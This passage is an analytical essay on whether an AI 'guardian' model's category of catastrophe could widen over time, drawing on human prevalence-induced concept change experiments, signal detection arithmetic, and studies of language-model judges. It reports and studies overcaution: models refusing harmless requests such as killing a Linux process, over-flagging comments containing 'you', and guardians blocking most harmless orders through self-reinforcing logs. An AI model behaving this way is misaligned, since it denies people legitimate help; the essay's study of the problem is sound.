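The worked example behaves in a similar way. Suppose the rare blue dots reach 2 on the scale instead of 1. The dot at 0.40 then has a range value of 0.20, its judged blueness falls to about 0.48, and the person goes back to saying "not blue". The boundary moves back to about 0.42, undoing roughly half of the shift. Undoing the rest would take a longer range or a person who gives more weight to range than to rank. Similarly, a few extreme cases could help keep a guardian's category narrow, even if they remained rare.

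### Carry-over from earlier cases

A rival account explains the widening by the influence of recent trials on the next one. The psychologist Robert Wilson proposed it in 2018 after fitting a model to Levari and colleagues' data. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, set out his equation, which in slightly rearranged form is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(b₀ + b₁ × current dot + b₂ × past dots + b₃ × past answers)])

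Here p is the chance of answering "blue", and b₀ is the person's general leaning towards that answer. The terms for past dots and past answers are running totals in which trials count for less the older they are.

Past dots and past answers usually affect judgements in opposite ways. An in-between shade looks bluer after a run of purple dots, because of the contrast. But someone who has just said "not blue" several times tends to repeat that answer. When blue dots are rare, recent dots are mostly purple and recent answers are mostly "not blue", so the category of blue widens if the contrast effect is stronger than the tendency to repeat.

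For example, suppose a person would call a certain shade "blue" half the time, and that after a run of purple dots, contrast adds 0.8 to the sum in the square brackets while repetition subtracts 0.3. The sum is 0.5, and the chance of answering "blue" rises to 62%. If repetition subtracted 0.6 instead, the chance would be only 55%.

Wilson found that contrast and repetition affect judgements even when the share of blue dots never changes. He used the strength of these effects in people who saw a steady share to predict how much the category would widen when blue dots became rare. On this account, the category widens because the ordinary influences of one trial on the next stop balancing out, and rarity adds no special process.

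Both accounts make a person's judgement depend on recent cases as well as on the case itself. The range experiment favours range-frequency theory, and the predictions from steady conditions favour carry-over. In a 2025 conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, Mühlbauer reports that range-frequency theory could predict both the size of the colour effect and its course over time. So could criterion-setting theory, an older model in which a person's threshold moves slightly after each trial. The data don't yet show which mechanism people use.

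Mühlbauer also had people judge how similar colours were, without naming any category. When 90% of the colours came from one category, these judgements changed too. This suggests that the mix of colours people are shown affects how they see each colour, as well as which category they choose for it.

### When people become stricter instead

Studies of people searching for rare targets had long found the opposite. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, describe an experiment in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in simulated X-ray images of baggage. When the share of bags containing a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, the volunteers missed considerably more of the weapons, mainly because they had become less willing to call an ambiguous shape a weapon. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, and they have also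 found it in radiologists and airport security staff.

Lyu and colleagues suspected that the difference came from whether people got feedback on whether their answers were right. One task involves searching a cluttered image and the other involves a single dot, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because older experiments had found the low-prevalence effect with single items too.

They recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without it. In both parts, dots from the blue half of the colour range made up 50% of the first 200 and 10% of the rest. With feedback, people became less ready to say "blue" after the drop. Without it, they became more ready, as in the Harvard studies. Their ability to tell the two halves apart, which signal detection theory calls sensitivity, hardly changed, so the shift was in their threshold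 for saying "blue".

Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the information that people can monitor. The table shows the results over 100 dots for a hypothetical person who is right about 90% of the dots from each half and doesn't change at all.

| In 100 dots | Half are blue | One in ten is blue |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue" answers | 50 | 18 |
| Blue dots missed | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 5 | 9 |

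Without feedback, people can monitor only their own answers. A person who used to call 50 dots in 100 blue may notice that they now call only 18 blue. The drop could mean that blue dots have become rarer or that the person has become too strict. Someone who suspects they have become too strict will try to correct for it by accepting more borderline dots as blue.

With feedback, people can track their errors. Misses and false alarms were equally common before blue dots became rare, but now nine in ten errors are false alarms, so the natural correction is to say "blue" less often. Neither this correction nor the one people make without feedback needs to be conscious, and the drop in blue dots prompts both.

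When the question is about a hidden fact, becoming stricter as real cases get rarer usually gives more correct answers. Suppose an X-ray shows a shape that is ten times as likely to appear in a bag with a gun as in one without. If half the bags contain guns, the chance that this one does is about 91%. If only 6% do, the chance is about 39%, and the best guess changes from gun to no gun. A screener might still open the bag because missing a gun is so dangerous, but that reason applied equally when guns were common, and their rarity is never itself a reason to become more suspicious.

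When people become stricter, they start to miss even obvious targets. In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues replaced the dots with shapes ranging from bumpy ("Kiki") to rounded ("Bouba"), and 48 people decided whether each shape was a Bouba. When Boubas were rare and people received feedback, they sometimes rejected even the roundest shapes.

This second experiment also showed that earlier feedback can prevent the widening. Half the participants began without feedback, and their category widened when Boubas became rare. The other half began with feedback. When they moved on to the part without it, they kept the strict threshold they had learned, and their category didn't widen. Earlier feedback gave less protection with the coloured dots. People who had started with feedback were stricter at the beginning of the next part, but they still became more willing to say "blue" as blue dots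 became rare.

Outside the laboratory, people rarely get complete feedback. Lyu and colleagues note that if the correct answers were already known, nobody would need a person to judge the cases. They suggest mixing some cases with known answers into a professional's ordinary work, but say nobody knows how well this partial feedback would work.

Feedback can also be lopsided. When airport staff flag a bag, someone opens it and discovers any false alarm at once, but a missed weapon usually leaves no trace. A guardian AI could have trouble noticing either kind of error. After it blocks an order for chemicals, no attack follows, whether the order was for a plot or a chemistry course.

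### How long a learned threshold lasts

Training with feedback would be a weak safeguard if its effect wore off within minutes. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, tested this with 803 users of a medical app, many of them medical students. They judged whether pictures of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, in blocks of 80. Melanomas made up 50% or 20% of a block, and users worked with or without feedback.

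After a block with feedback, users were stricter in their next block if they had seen few melanomas and less strict if they had seen many. This effect was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and it didn't weaken significantly with the time between blocks, which could be a day or more.

Blocks without feedback had no reliable influence on the next block. This is only weak evidence that widening fades quickly, because there was hardly any widening to carry over. Without feedback, the average threshold fell only from 0.34 to 0.31 when melanomas were rare, which could easily be chance.

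People can also become stricter when they know that targets are rare, even without feedback, according to earlier work reviewed by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. This seems to conflict with Study 2 of the Harvard series, in which students knew that blue dots would become rarer and widened their category anyway. However, a cell is either cancerous or not, so the rarity of cancer is evidence about an unclear cell in a way that the rarity of blue dots is not evidence about a dot in plain view.

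### How reliable the widening is

The colour effect has mostly held up in other researchers' tests. Lyu and colleagues found it online, and Mühlbauer found it in two experiments. The exception is a failed replication that the researcher Lukas Roeseler reported in March 2026 on *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page for replication requests run by FORRT, an organisation that promotes open research. He wrote that he had reproduced the results of Study 1 from the original data, but that a student he supervised had failed to replicate the study with new online participants. He gives no sample size or results, and is looking for partners to try again. One unpublished failure isn't strong evidence against several successes, but it is a reason to run a large laboratory replication.

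Results with real-world images are weaker. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe asked 25 novices and 21 people with medical or laboratory training to pick out blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia, as the cells' share fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became stricter, the experts less so than the novices. Without feedback, the average threshold moved slightly towards widening, but the change was not statistically significant. Prevalence also fell much less than in the Harvard research, so the test may have been less likely to reveal an effect. Their review describes similarly mixed results from studies where people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. Some found widening without feedback and one found no change.

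They conclude that the low-prevalence effect is the more robust of the two. People widen a category most reliably when they get no feedback, don't know how common the targets are, and have no clear standard for what counts as one. "Catastrophe" could easily be such a category, especially for risks that have never led to a disaster.

People also differ in how much they shift. Devine and colleagues gave the dot and research-proposal tasks to 60 adults aged 18 to 35 and 60 aged 60 or over. The older group's categories widened less in both tasks. Under Wilson's model, this appeared to be partly because older adults were more likely to repeat their previous answers. If so, their smaller shift doesn't necessarily mean they had a firmer grasp of the category.

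Confidence may also matter. *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a 2026 conference abstract by Ammalainen and Eppinger, reports a preregistered study of 81 people who judged Bouba and Kiki shapes. Those who were more confident before Boubas became rare made fewer false alarms afterwards. The researchers measured confidence but didn't manipulate it, so some other difference between people could explain the link.

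Evidence on body size is mixed. In 2022, a team led by Sean Devine reported that young women who saw more and more thin bodies became more likely to call average bodies overweight. Albrecht and Spektor note that the effect has appeared in judgements of women's bodies but not of men's, and suggest that media stereotypes may be involved. Range-frequency theory alone wouldn't predict this difference, because its arithmetic is the same for any scale.

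Clearer Thinking, an organisation that replicates recent psychology studies, repeated the experiment on women's bodies with 201 participants, compared with 419 in the original, and found no significant effect. The replicators blame the design for this result and don't treat it as strong evidence against the effect. The researchers had set the dividing line between "thin" and "overweight" so low that the ambiguous bodies counted as overweight and became rare along with the clearly overweight ones. In the last 200 trials, for example, one of the most informative images made up only 51 of the 20,000 pictures shown to the group that saw more thin bodies. That group called it overweight about 16% of the time, against 11% in the steady group. The difference is in the predicted direction but rests on very few answers.

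### From one session to several decades

All these experiments are very short compared with the changes Haslam describes. A category that shifts within a laboratory session may shift back just as quickly when clear cases return. Albrecht and Spektor note that existing theories leave open whether the experience changes the category itself or only affects judgements while the unusual mix of cases lasts. Speerforck and colleagues say they don't know how longer exposure would affect their result.

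The experiments leave out how, over decades, people argue about definitions, write them into manuals and laws, and teach them to newcomers. These activities could make a temporary shift permanent, for instance if a committee wrote a new definition while serious cases were rare. They could also stop a shift, because people can check their judgements against a written definition.

The experiments also test only one of the two kinds of expansion. The dots and faces lie on a single scale from clear members to clear non-members, and the analysis places even the varied research proposals on a scale of how ethical they are. A shift along such a scale resembles vertical expansion, but the historical evidence is stronger for horizontal expansion. Rarity can explain why a purplish dot starts to look blue, but not why people would apply the word "blue" to something that isn't a colour.

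Levari and colleagues suggest that their finding may help explain why organisations that fight social problems sometimes fail to recognise their own success. Staff would judge the remaining cases against a milder background, because their own work had removed the worst ones. The proposal is plausible, but the participants were students who had done nothing to make the blue dots rarer. A test would have to follow people such as ethics reviewers over several years and regularly ask them to rejudge the same set of old cases.

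## Whether a model's category moves through use alone

Judging one dot can change how a person sees the next, because the person remembers it. But using a deployed language model usually doesn't change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any text. If a guardian AI with fixed weights judges an order for enzymes on Monday, a million other orders during the week, and the same enzyme order again on Friday, the odds of each verdict are the same both times. The verdict itself could still differ, because models choose their words partly at random.

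Use alone could move the category only through text. One source is the context, which is everything the model receives along with a case, including its instructions and any earlier cases in the same conversation. Another is a memory store, where an AI agent saves notes and looks them up later. Developers can also train the model further, but that changes its weights, so use alone would no longer be the cause.

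A guardian that starts every case with a fresh context and no memory of earlier cases can't react to threats becoming rare, because it has no way to detect the change. Its category could be badly wrong, but the error would stay the same over time.

### The best threshold when threats are rare

Suppose a guardian did learn that threats had become rare. Signal detection theory gives an exact answer to what it should do. Let the strength of evidence in harmless cases follow a bell curve centred on 0, and in threats a curve of the same width centred on d, the guardian's sensitivity. Evidence of strength x is then exp(dx − d²/2) times as likely to come from a threat as from a harmless case. If a share p of all cases are threats, the guardian should block a case when

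[p/(1 − p)] × exp(dx − d²/2) × cost of a miss > cost of a false alarm

The first two factors are the odds that this case is a threat, so the rule weighs the expected cost of letting the case through against the expected cost of blocking it. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best threshold:

threshold = d/2 + (1/d) ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

The first term is the midpoint between the two curves. The second is how far the threshold should be from that midpoint, called c in signal detection theory. The table gives the results for a guardian with d = 2.

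| Share of threats | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Threats blocked | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 6% | 1 | 2.4 | 35% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 1,000 | −2.5 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 6% | 1,000 | −1.1 | 99.9% | 86% |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |

If a miss and a false alarm are treated as equally bad, the guardian's threshold rises from 1.0 to about 2.4 when the share of threats falls from 50% to 6%. The category narrows, which is the opposite of what the Harvard students did with blue dots. The guardian misses about two-thirds of the remaining threats, but its threshold is right if a miss really is no worse than a false alarm.

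If missing a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold when 6% of cases are threats is about −1.1, and the guardian blocks about 86% of harmless cases. Nothing has drifted, though someone who saw those figures might well call this concept creep. A low threshold can be a correct response to high stakes, and this guardian would have blocked an even larger share of harmless cases when threats were common.

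As with the screener of X-rayed bags, high stakes can explain why the guardian's threshold is low, but not why it would fall as threats get rarer. For the threshold to fall, the guardian's sensitivity or its estimate of the stakes or of the number of threats would have to change, or the guardian would have to depart from the best rule.

The factor of 1,000 is disputable. Blocking a hospital's order for reagents may lead to deaths, and people who disagree about how much weight to give such harms will disagree about the threshold even if they agree on every fact. This disagreement would matter less if the guardian were more sensitive. With d = 4 instead of 2, and the same 6% share of threats and factor of 1,000, the guardian would still block 99.9% of threats but only about 17% of harmless cases.

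Language models don't calculate this formula when they judge a case. It is a benchmark for telling a sensible adjustment from a distortion.

### A small network with a rare category

Albrecht and Spektor asked whether a simple learning system would widen a rare category as people do. They argue that models trained to minimise errors should generally favour the category that has become common, unless developers give extra weight to the rare one or to missing it.

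To test this, they trained a small recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries some information forward. Each case was a number between 0 and 1, and the network saw five numbers at a time. Numbers above 0.5 mostly belonged to one category and numbers below it to the other. The two were equally common in the first half of the training cases, but 90% of the numbers in the second half came from the lower range. The researchers then tested the network without feedback.

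When the two categories were equally common in the test, the network did well on both. When the upper category was rare, the network found only 61% of the 161 cases that belonged there. It raised almost no false alarms, as 99% of the cases it placed in that category did belong there. People who widen a rare category instead miss few cases and raise many false alarms.

The result is weaker evidence of narrowing than it seems, because the boundary may not have moved. The formula that generated the labels made them partly random near 0.5, so some numbers in the lower range got the upper label and no rule could have identified them. If the test used those labels, a network that kept its boundary at exactly 0.5 would have a recall of about 0.60. The number of rare cases suggests that the test did use them, since a strict cut-off at 0.5 would have produced about 100, not 161.

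Under either reading, the network showed no sign of widening the rare category. But it was tiny, with a single memory unit in the reported version, and it learned from synthetic numbers. Albrecht and Spektor got similar results with larger versions, and acknowledge that more complex systems might behave differently. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, including many comparisons between cases, and could learn ways of judging that this network had no way to learn.

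### Earlier cases in the same conversation

No known experiment has repeated Levari and colleagues' study of people with a language model, but several studies have come close by varying what the model sees alongside a case.

The earliest study comes from research on search engines, where models rate how relevant a passage is to a query. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had four models rate passages in batches. Each batch began with four or eight passages that were either all irrelevant or all highly relevant, followed by moderately relevant ones, which human assessors had scored 2 out of 3. Both GPT models and the smaller of two Llama 2 models scored the moderate passages higher after irrelevant ones. Human assessors show the same contrast effect, which resembles the widening of "blue" after a run of purple dots. But the larger Llama 2 model showed the effect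 only in the shortest batches, and the effect slightly reversed in the longest.

These models are now old, and the size of the effect depends on the instructions. In a follow-up, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) told models to imitate people with particular personalities. Imitating someone very open to new ideas reduced the influence of earlier passages in all eight set-ups for Llama 3 70B but in only two of eight for GPT-3.5, so the persona that works best for one model may not help with another.

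Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found a similar contrast in newer models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged the same 30 research proposals 200 times, with all 30 in one context and in a new random order each time. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. Up to about half of this gap could arise without any contrast effect, because the proposals left over after a strong one are slightly weaker on average. But the tendency remained after controlling for each proposal's quality, and it appeared in all three judges.

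If the same tendency held for threats, a guardian that had just passed a long run of harmless orders would be slightly more likely to block the next one. Its category would widen as threats became rare, as people's categories do. The effect would probably be small. Gemini accepted 68.6% of proposals overall, and even if every previous verdict had been a rejection, its acceptance rate should have risen by only about 4 points. Claude's verdicts depended on the previous three, so its shift could be larger.

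Strictness also varied by more than this from one batch to the next, for no obvious reason. For GPT-5.4-mini, a proposal with an even chance of passing in an average batch would have only about a one in four chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter. An operator comparing two conversations could easily mistake this random variation for drift.

#### Lopsided histories

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested more directly whether earlier verdicts influence later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each item came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions, whose answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. In about 15% of the comparisons, the model's usual answer after earlier questions differed from the one it gave in a fresh conversation.

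The direction of the effect is unclear. Temkit concludes that models follow the prevailing answer, so a history of rejections leads to more rejections. By the paper's own formula, however, the chance of a "no" fell by about 11 percentage points after mostly negative histories, 10 after balanced ones and 5 after mostly positive ones. On this reading, any history made the models more lenient than a fresh start, and mostly negative histories made them the most lenient. The examples support this reading. In one, GPT-4.1 Nano always rejected a comment that called a proposal the dumbest idea its writer had ever heard when the conversation was fresh, but always accepted it after ten mostly negative verdicts.

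Once threats are rare, the guardian's history will consist mostly of approvals. If models follow the prevailing answer, its category of catastrophe would narrow. If the formula is right, the guardian would be stricter after a history full of approvals than after one full of rejections, as people are, but more lenient than with no history.

Two of Temkit's other findings don't depend on the direction of the shift. The effect was about twice as large for items on which the model gave mixed answers in fresh conversations, which are the cases where creep would begin. Five earlier questions also had about as much influence as fifty, although in a follow-up on code review, the effect on Llama 3.2 3B did grow somewhat with longer histories. The shift disappears when a new conversation starts, so Temkit's main advice is to judge each important case in a fresh one.

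#### Harmful sentences in a long list

The evidence is different when a model must pick harmful items out of a long text. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three models numbered lists of sentences and asked which were hateful, offensive or toxic. They varied the share of harmful sentences from 5% to 50%.

The models missed a larger proportion of the harmful sentences when these were rare, much like the volunteers who searched X-ray images for rare weapons. Overall performance was best when around 25% of the sentences were harmful. At 50%, the models labelled more of the harmless sentences as harmful. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the models have a built-in expectation of how common harmful text is.

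The models also flagged fewer sentences when they judged them in long lists. Llama 3 flagged 71% of the sentences from a hate-speech collection when it saw them one at a time, although only 38% were hateful. In the long lists, the share it flagged was much closer to the true share, but it often picked the wrong sentences. So using a fresh context for every case protects against drift, but it can leave a category that was too broad from the start unchanged.

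When the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. This may have little to do with thresholds, because a model could simply lose track of items in a long text, which in signal detection terms would be a drop in sensitivity. The three models were also fairly small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the lists were random sentences, not real conversations.

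These results conflict with the contrast effects in the studies of passages and research proposals. A likely reason is that the models in those studies gave a verdict on every item, whereas here they gave one answer that named only the harmful sentences, so they could miss a sentence without ever judging it. A guardian that scans a month of orders for suspicious ones would have a task closer to this one, while a guardian that must approve or block every order would have a task closer to those in the other studies.

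#### A hundred bad examples

A guardian's context might also contain examples of bad judgement, perhaps because an earlier mistake is still in the conversation. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether such examples can change a model's general tendencies, such as seeking more resources than a task requires. Before each test question, Kaplan placed 100 exchanges in which the model, Qwen3.5-9B, appeared to have already given medical advice. The advice was all harmful in one condition and all correct in another.

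The harmful examples barely changed the answers. On the questions about self-interest, the rate of acceptable answers differed by less than 1 percentage point between the two conditions, and the measurement was precise enough to rule out a shift of more than about 2.5 points. The model gave no harmful advice on the 194 new medical questions it answered.

But the model answered fewer questions after harmful examples. It left 55 of 790 test questions and 46 of 240 medical questions unanswered because it used its whole text allowance on reasoning, whereas it left none unanswered after correct examples. For a guardian, this could matter as much as a changed verdict, because an order that needs its approval is blocked if it doesn't answer.

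Kaplan ran this test only with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on. In the same study, reasoning hid much of the effect of harmful fine-tuning (further training on new examples), so the harmful examples in this test might have had more influence with reasoning off. The model also mentioned being tested in 75% of its reasoning after the harmful examples, against 39% after the correct ones, and may have treated the situation as artificial. The study measured the model's dispositions, not which cases it includes in a category.

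#### Written rules and stored knowledge

People in the dot experiments kept shifting even when the researchers asked them to be consistent. A model with a written rule in its context may shift less. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) gave four advanced models an initial rule and then changed the conditions so that the rule no longer fitted. All four were slow to adapt to some degree. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 hardly adapted at all, while Claude Opus 4.5 remained flexible. Such rigidity would help a guardian with the right rule, but it would also make a bad rule harder to correct through experience.

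What a model learned before deployment can also persist despite new context. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested whether a model's idea of a category changes sensibly with added detail. For example, "fast" should become less likely when an aeroplane has broken engines. Models of every size tested had difficulty making such adjustments. These were base models, without later training to follow instructions, and the study didn't vary how common anything was. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a few hundred harmless orders would rewrite what a model has learned about catastrophes.

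### Memory

A shift within a conversation ends with that conversation, but a memory store can persist across thousands of conversations. No known study follows the category of an agent with memory over time. The nearest evidence concerns old scores that appear in new evaluations. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes several ways this can happen: a revised document may carry a tag with its earlier score, one stage of a system may pass its label to the next, or a model's input may include the result of its own previous evaluation. The paper concludes that prior scores compromise the independence of later ones. It doesn't establish whether many such influences would add up or in which direction.

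A guardian could start blocking more orders without any change in its weights if it estimated the share of threats from how many orders it had blocked. Take the guardian from the table with 6% threats and a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. It blocks about 87% of all orders. If it reads its log and concludes that 87% of orders are threats, the formula moves its threshold from −1.1 to about −3.4, and it blocks practically everything. The real number of threats hasn't changed, but the guardian has counted its false alarms as threats.

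If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the same mistake has the opposite effect. The guardian starts with a threshold of 2.4 and blocks about 3% of orders, although 6% are threats. If it takes the 3% as the true share, it raises its threshold and blocks fewer than 2%. The share keeps falling with each repetition, so a log of this kind amplifies whatever bias the guardian started with.

An agent could also use its memory as a set of precedents. For example, a guardian might start with one stored threat at 80 and one stored harmless case at 20 on a danger scale from 0 to 100. It gives each new case the verdict of the most similar stored case, then stores the new case with that verdict.

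If a case at 55 arrives first, it counts as a threat because it is closer to 80 than to 20. A case at 45 is then closer to 55 than to 20, so it counts as a threat too. If the case at 45 arrives first, it is closer to 20 and counts as harmless, and the case at 55 is then closer to 45 than to 80, so it also counts as harmless. The order of arrival alone determines whether both cases count as threats or both count as harmless.

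Under this rule, the category wouldn't necessarily widen as threats became rare. Most new cases would be mild, and the guardian would store them as harmless precedents, which would tend to raise the boundary. Widening would be more likely if the guardian stored only its alarms. It might reasonably do this if its memory were limited, since alarms seem more worth remembering. Each new alarm could then make a slightly milder case look familiar, with no harmless precedents to offset this effect.

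Real agents are less mechanical than this. A language model processes a retrieved case alongside its instructions and can treat the case as not comparable, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. A test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give identical copies of an agent the same long series of cases, saving past verdicts for some copies and deleting them for others. They would reduce the share of clear threats for half of each group and have every copy rejudge a fixed set of borderline cases at intervals.

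If the category did move, operators could reverse the change by deleting the stored verdicts, because the weights would not have changed. They would lose that option if developers had meanwhile trained a new version of the guardian on those verdicts.

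## How training and retraining can widen a category

Training changes a model's weights, so the effects on a category last from one conversation to the next. Even one round of training can make a category too broad, because a model learns from everything its examples have in common, including things that don't matter. If later rounds use labels that earlier versions of the model produced, the category could keep changing.

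### Harmless cues in harmful requests

Developers commonly teach a chat model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the model learns to associate refusal with the whole request, including "can you help me" and the idea of making a video. Xue and colleagues call such cues refusal triggers. The model may then refuse a request for help with an ordinary video because it contains the same cues.

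To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open the cabinet legally. GPT-4o also rewrote each harmless request at three levels, each less like the original. By the last level, the example request no longer mentioned a filing cabinet.

The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 refused these requests. The original model rarely refused. One copy then learned only from refusals. In another copy's training, harmless requests with helpful answers carried four-fifths of the weight.

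| Harmless request | Original model | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the harmful one | 3.6% | 100% | 71% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 71% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64% |
| Level 3, least similar | 2.0% | 96% | 45% |

The copy trained only on refusals refused almost everything, so it provides little evidence about cues. The other copy refused less often as requests got further from the original harmful one. Before this training, the model refused few requests at any distance, so the training must have caused most of this pattern.

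Harmless examples help most when they contain the same cues as the harmful ones. A model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems when the harmless part of its training data was Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 examples. It refused 1% when the harmless part was instead just 248 examples built from the cues that triggered refusals. With those 248 examples, however, the model still refused 59% of the harmless questions in a hard test, and it complied with 8% of harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 1.4% with Alpaca.

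This evidence suggests that a guardian's developers should train it on harmless cases from laboratories, such as chemistry courses, because harmless cases in general would do much less to weaken its association between laboratory cues and the threat.

### Refusals that spread to other topics

Refusals can also spread well beyond the subject of the training data. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues set out to train the model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but keep answering factual questions about politics. After training on harmful political requests alone, the model refused 85% of such requests, up from 9%. But it also refused 74% of the safe requests in XSTest, up from 2%. XSTest consists largely of harmless questions that contain alarming words, and most are unrelated to political persuasion.

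This is a clear case of horizontal expansion from a single round of training. The training also cut the model's rate of unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests from 26% to 0.14%. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that they can't separate this gain from the rise in false refusals.

They had more success training the model on pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. When tested on new pairs, the model wrongly refused 33% of the harmless requests without this training and 4% with it. Its refusals of harmful requests fell only from 92% to 88%. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.8 to 2.9, and the threshold (c) rose from about −0.5 to 0.3. The training made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as less likely to refuse. The system prompts that Gupta and Tanwisuth studied mostly moved the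 threshold.

Released models vary widely in how often they refuse harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, refusal rates ranged from 0.26% for DeepSeek-R1-7B to 40.70% for Airavata-7B. The audit included several generations of Llama and Qwen but none of today's leading systems.

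How often a model refused harmless requests was almost unrelated to how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03), so over-refusal is not simply a consequence of making a model safe. Airavata complied with 11.7% of harmful requests despite refusing many harmless ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones.

The audit also found that Llama-3.1-8B refused about 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and that the older Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish. Hateful text often names such groups, so a model could easily learn to treat the name as a cue for hateful content.

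The best-known examples come from older chat models. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes models from 2023 that declined to explain how to "kill" a process, which in computing means stopping a program. One replied that it would be unethical to harm a Linux process "or any other living being". Lambert blames the developers' choices of data and the models' system prompts as well as the training method, and writes that such refusals have become less prominent.

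### The word "you"

The most detailed study of a harmless cue looked at how toxic comments are labelled. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with crowd workers on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Several people, usually four, had rated each comment without seeing the comment it replied to. Yue and Vance counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic or very toxic, and 7.6% of the comments met this standard. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged about 22% when given the same question and definitions.

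Haiku's extra flags were more common in comments that used "you" often. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12.1% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 50.9% of those with four or more. A single human rater, compared with the majority of the others, flagged 5.9% and 10.0%. Haiku's rate still rose from 8.3% to 42.9% when Yue and Vance looked only at comments that no rater had marked as toxic or insulting, which makes it less likely that people who write "you" a lot are just ruder in ways that the raters missed.

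The researchers also tested the effect of swapping "you" and "they". Haiku called the comment "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same comment with "they" in place of "you". In a sample of clearly harmless replies from deep within discussions, this kind of edit reduced the share Haiku flagged as toxic from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%. This is strong evidence that the word "you" itself affects Haiku's verdict.

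The word "you" better explains which harmless comments Haiku flags than how many it flags. When Yue and Vance replaced every "you" in a 5% sample of the corpus, Haiku's overall false-alarm rate fell only from 18.8% to 15.8%. The remaining false alarms must have other causes, perhaps a lower threshold. But a low threshold can't explain why false alarms are more common in comments with many second-person words. When they made seven language models flag only about as many comments as the crowd did, every model still flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none.

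Yue and Vance don't trace the cue to particular training data. Refusal triggers may explain it, since people usually address an insult to someone. Removing the word from toxic comments reduced the share that Haiku flagged from 74% to 65%, so the word does help Haiku find real toxicity. When the researchers told Haiku in writing that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, the bias they were trying to remove grew by about a fifth.

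Haiku's category of toxicity is too broad, but there is no sign that it drifted. When Haiku labeled the sample again in a later batch, only 2.4% of its flags changed. An overly broad category can still look like drift if comments that address someone become more common. Replies deep in a discussion address someone more often than opening comments do, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels showed it falling slightly. If a forum's users gradually began to address each other more, labels from an unchanged model would show them becoming more toxic.

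### When a model's labels train its successor

Language models may soon produce many of the labels that researchers and developers rely on. Google's Perspective API, a standard tool for measuring toxicity, closes at the end of 2026, and Yue and Vance expect language models to replace it. If a developer trained a new filter on Haiku's labels for the news comments, about 275,000 comments would count as toxic in its training data, compared with about 95,000 under the crowd's labels. The filter would learn Haiku's broader category and perhaps add errors of its own. Developers could then use its labels to train another filter.

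A toy model shows how such errors might add up. Suppose developers retrain a guardian every year. Most of the labels are the current guardian's own verdicts, but a share *a* comes from people who judge new cases correctly. Suppose also that each round of training leaves the threshold 0.02 lower than the labels imply, for example because the guardian's raters reward caution. The numbers are invented.

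Let *s* be how far the guardian's threshold has fallen below the correct one. The labels from the old guardian carry its shift and the fresh ones carry none, so the average shift in the training data is (1 − *a*) × *s*. Training then adds 0.02:

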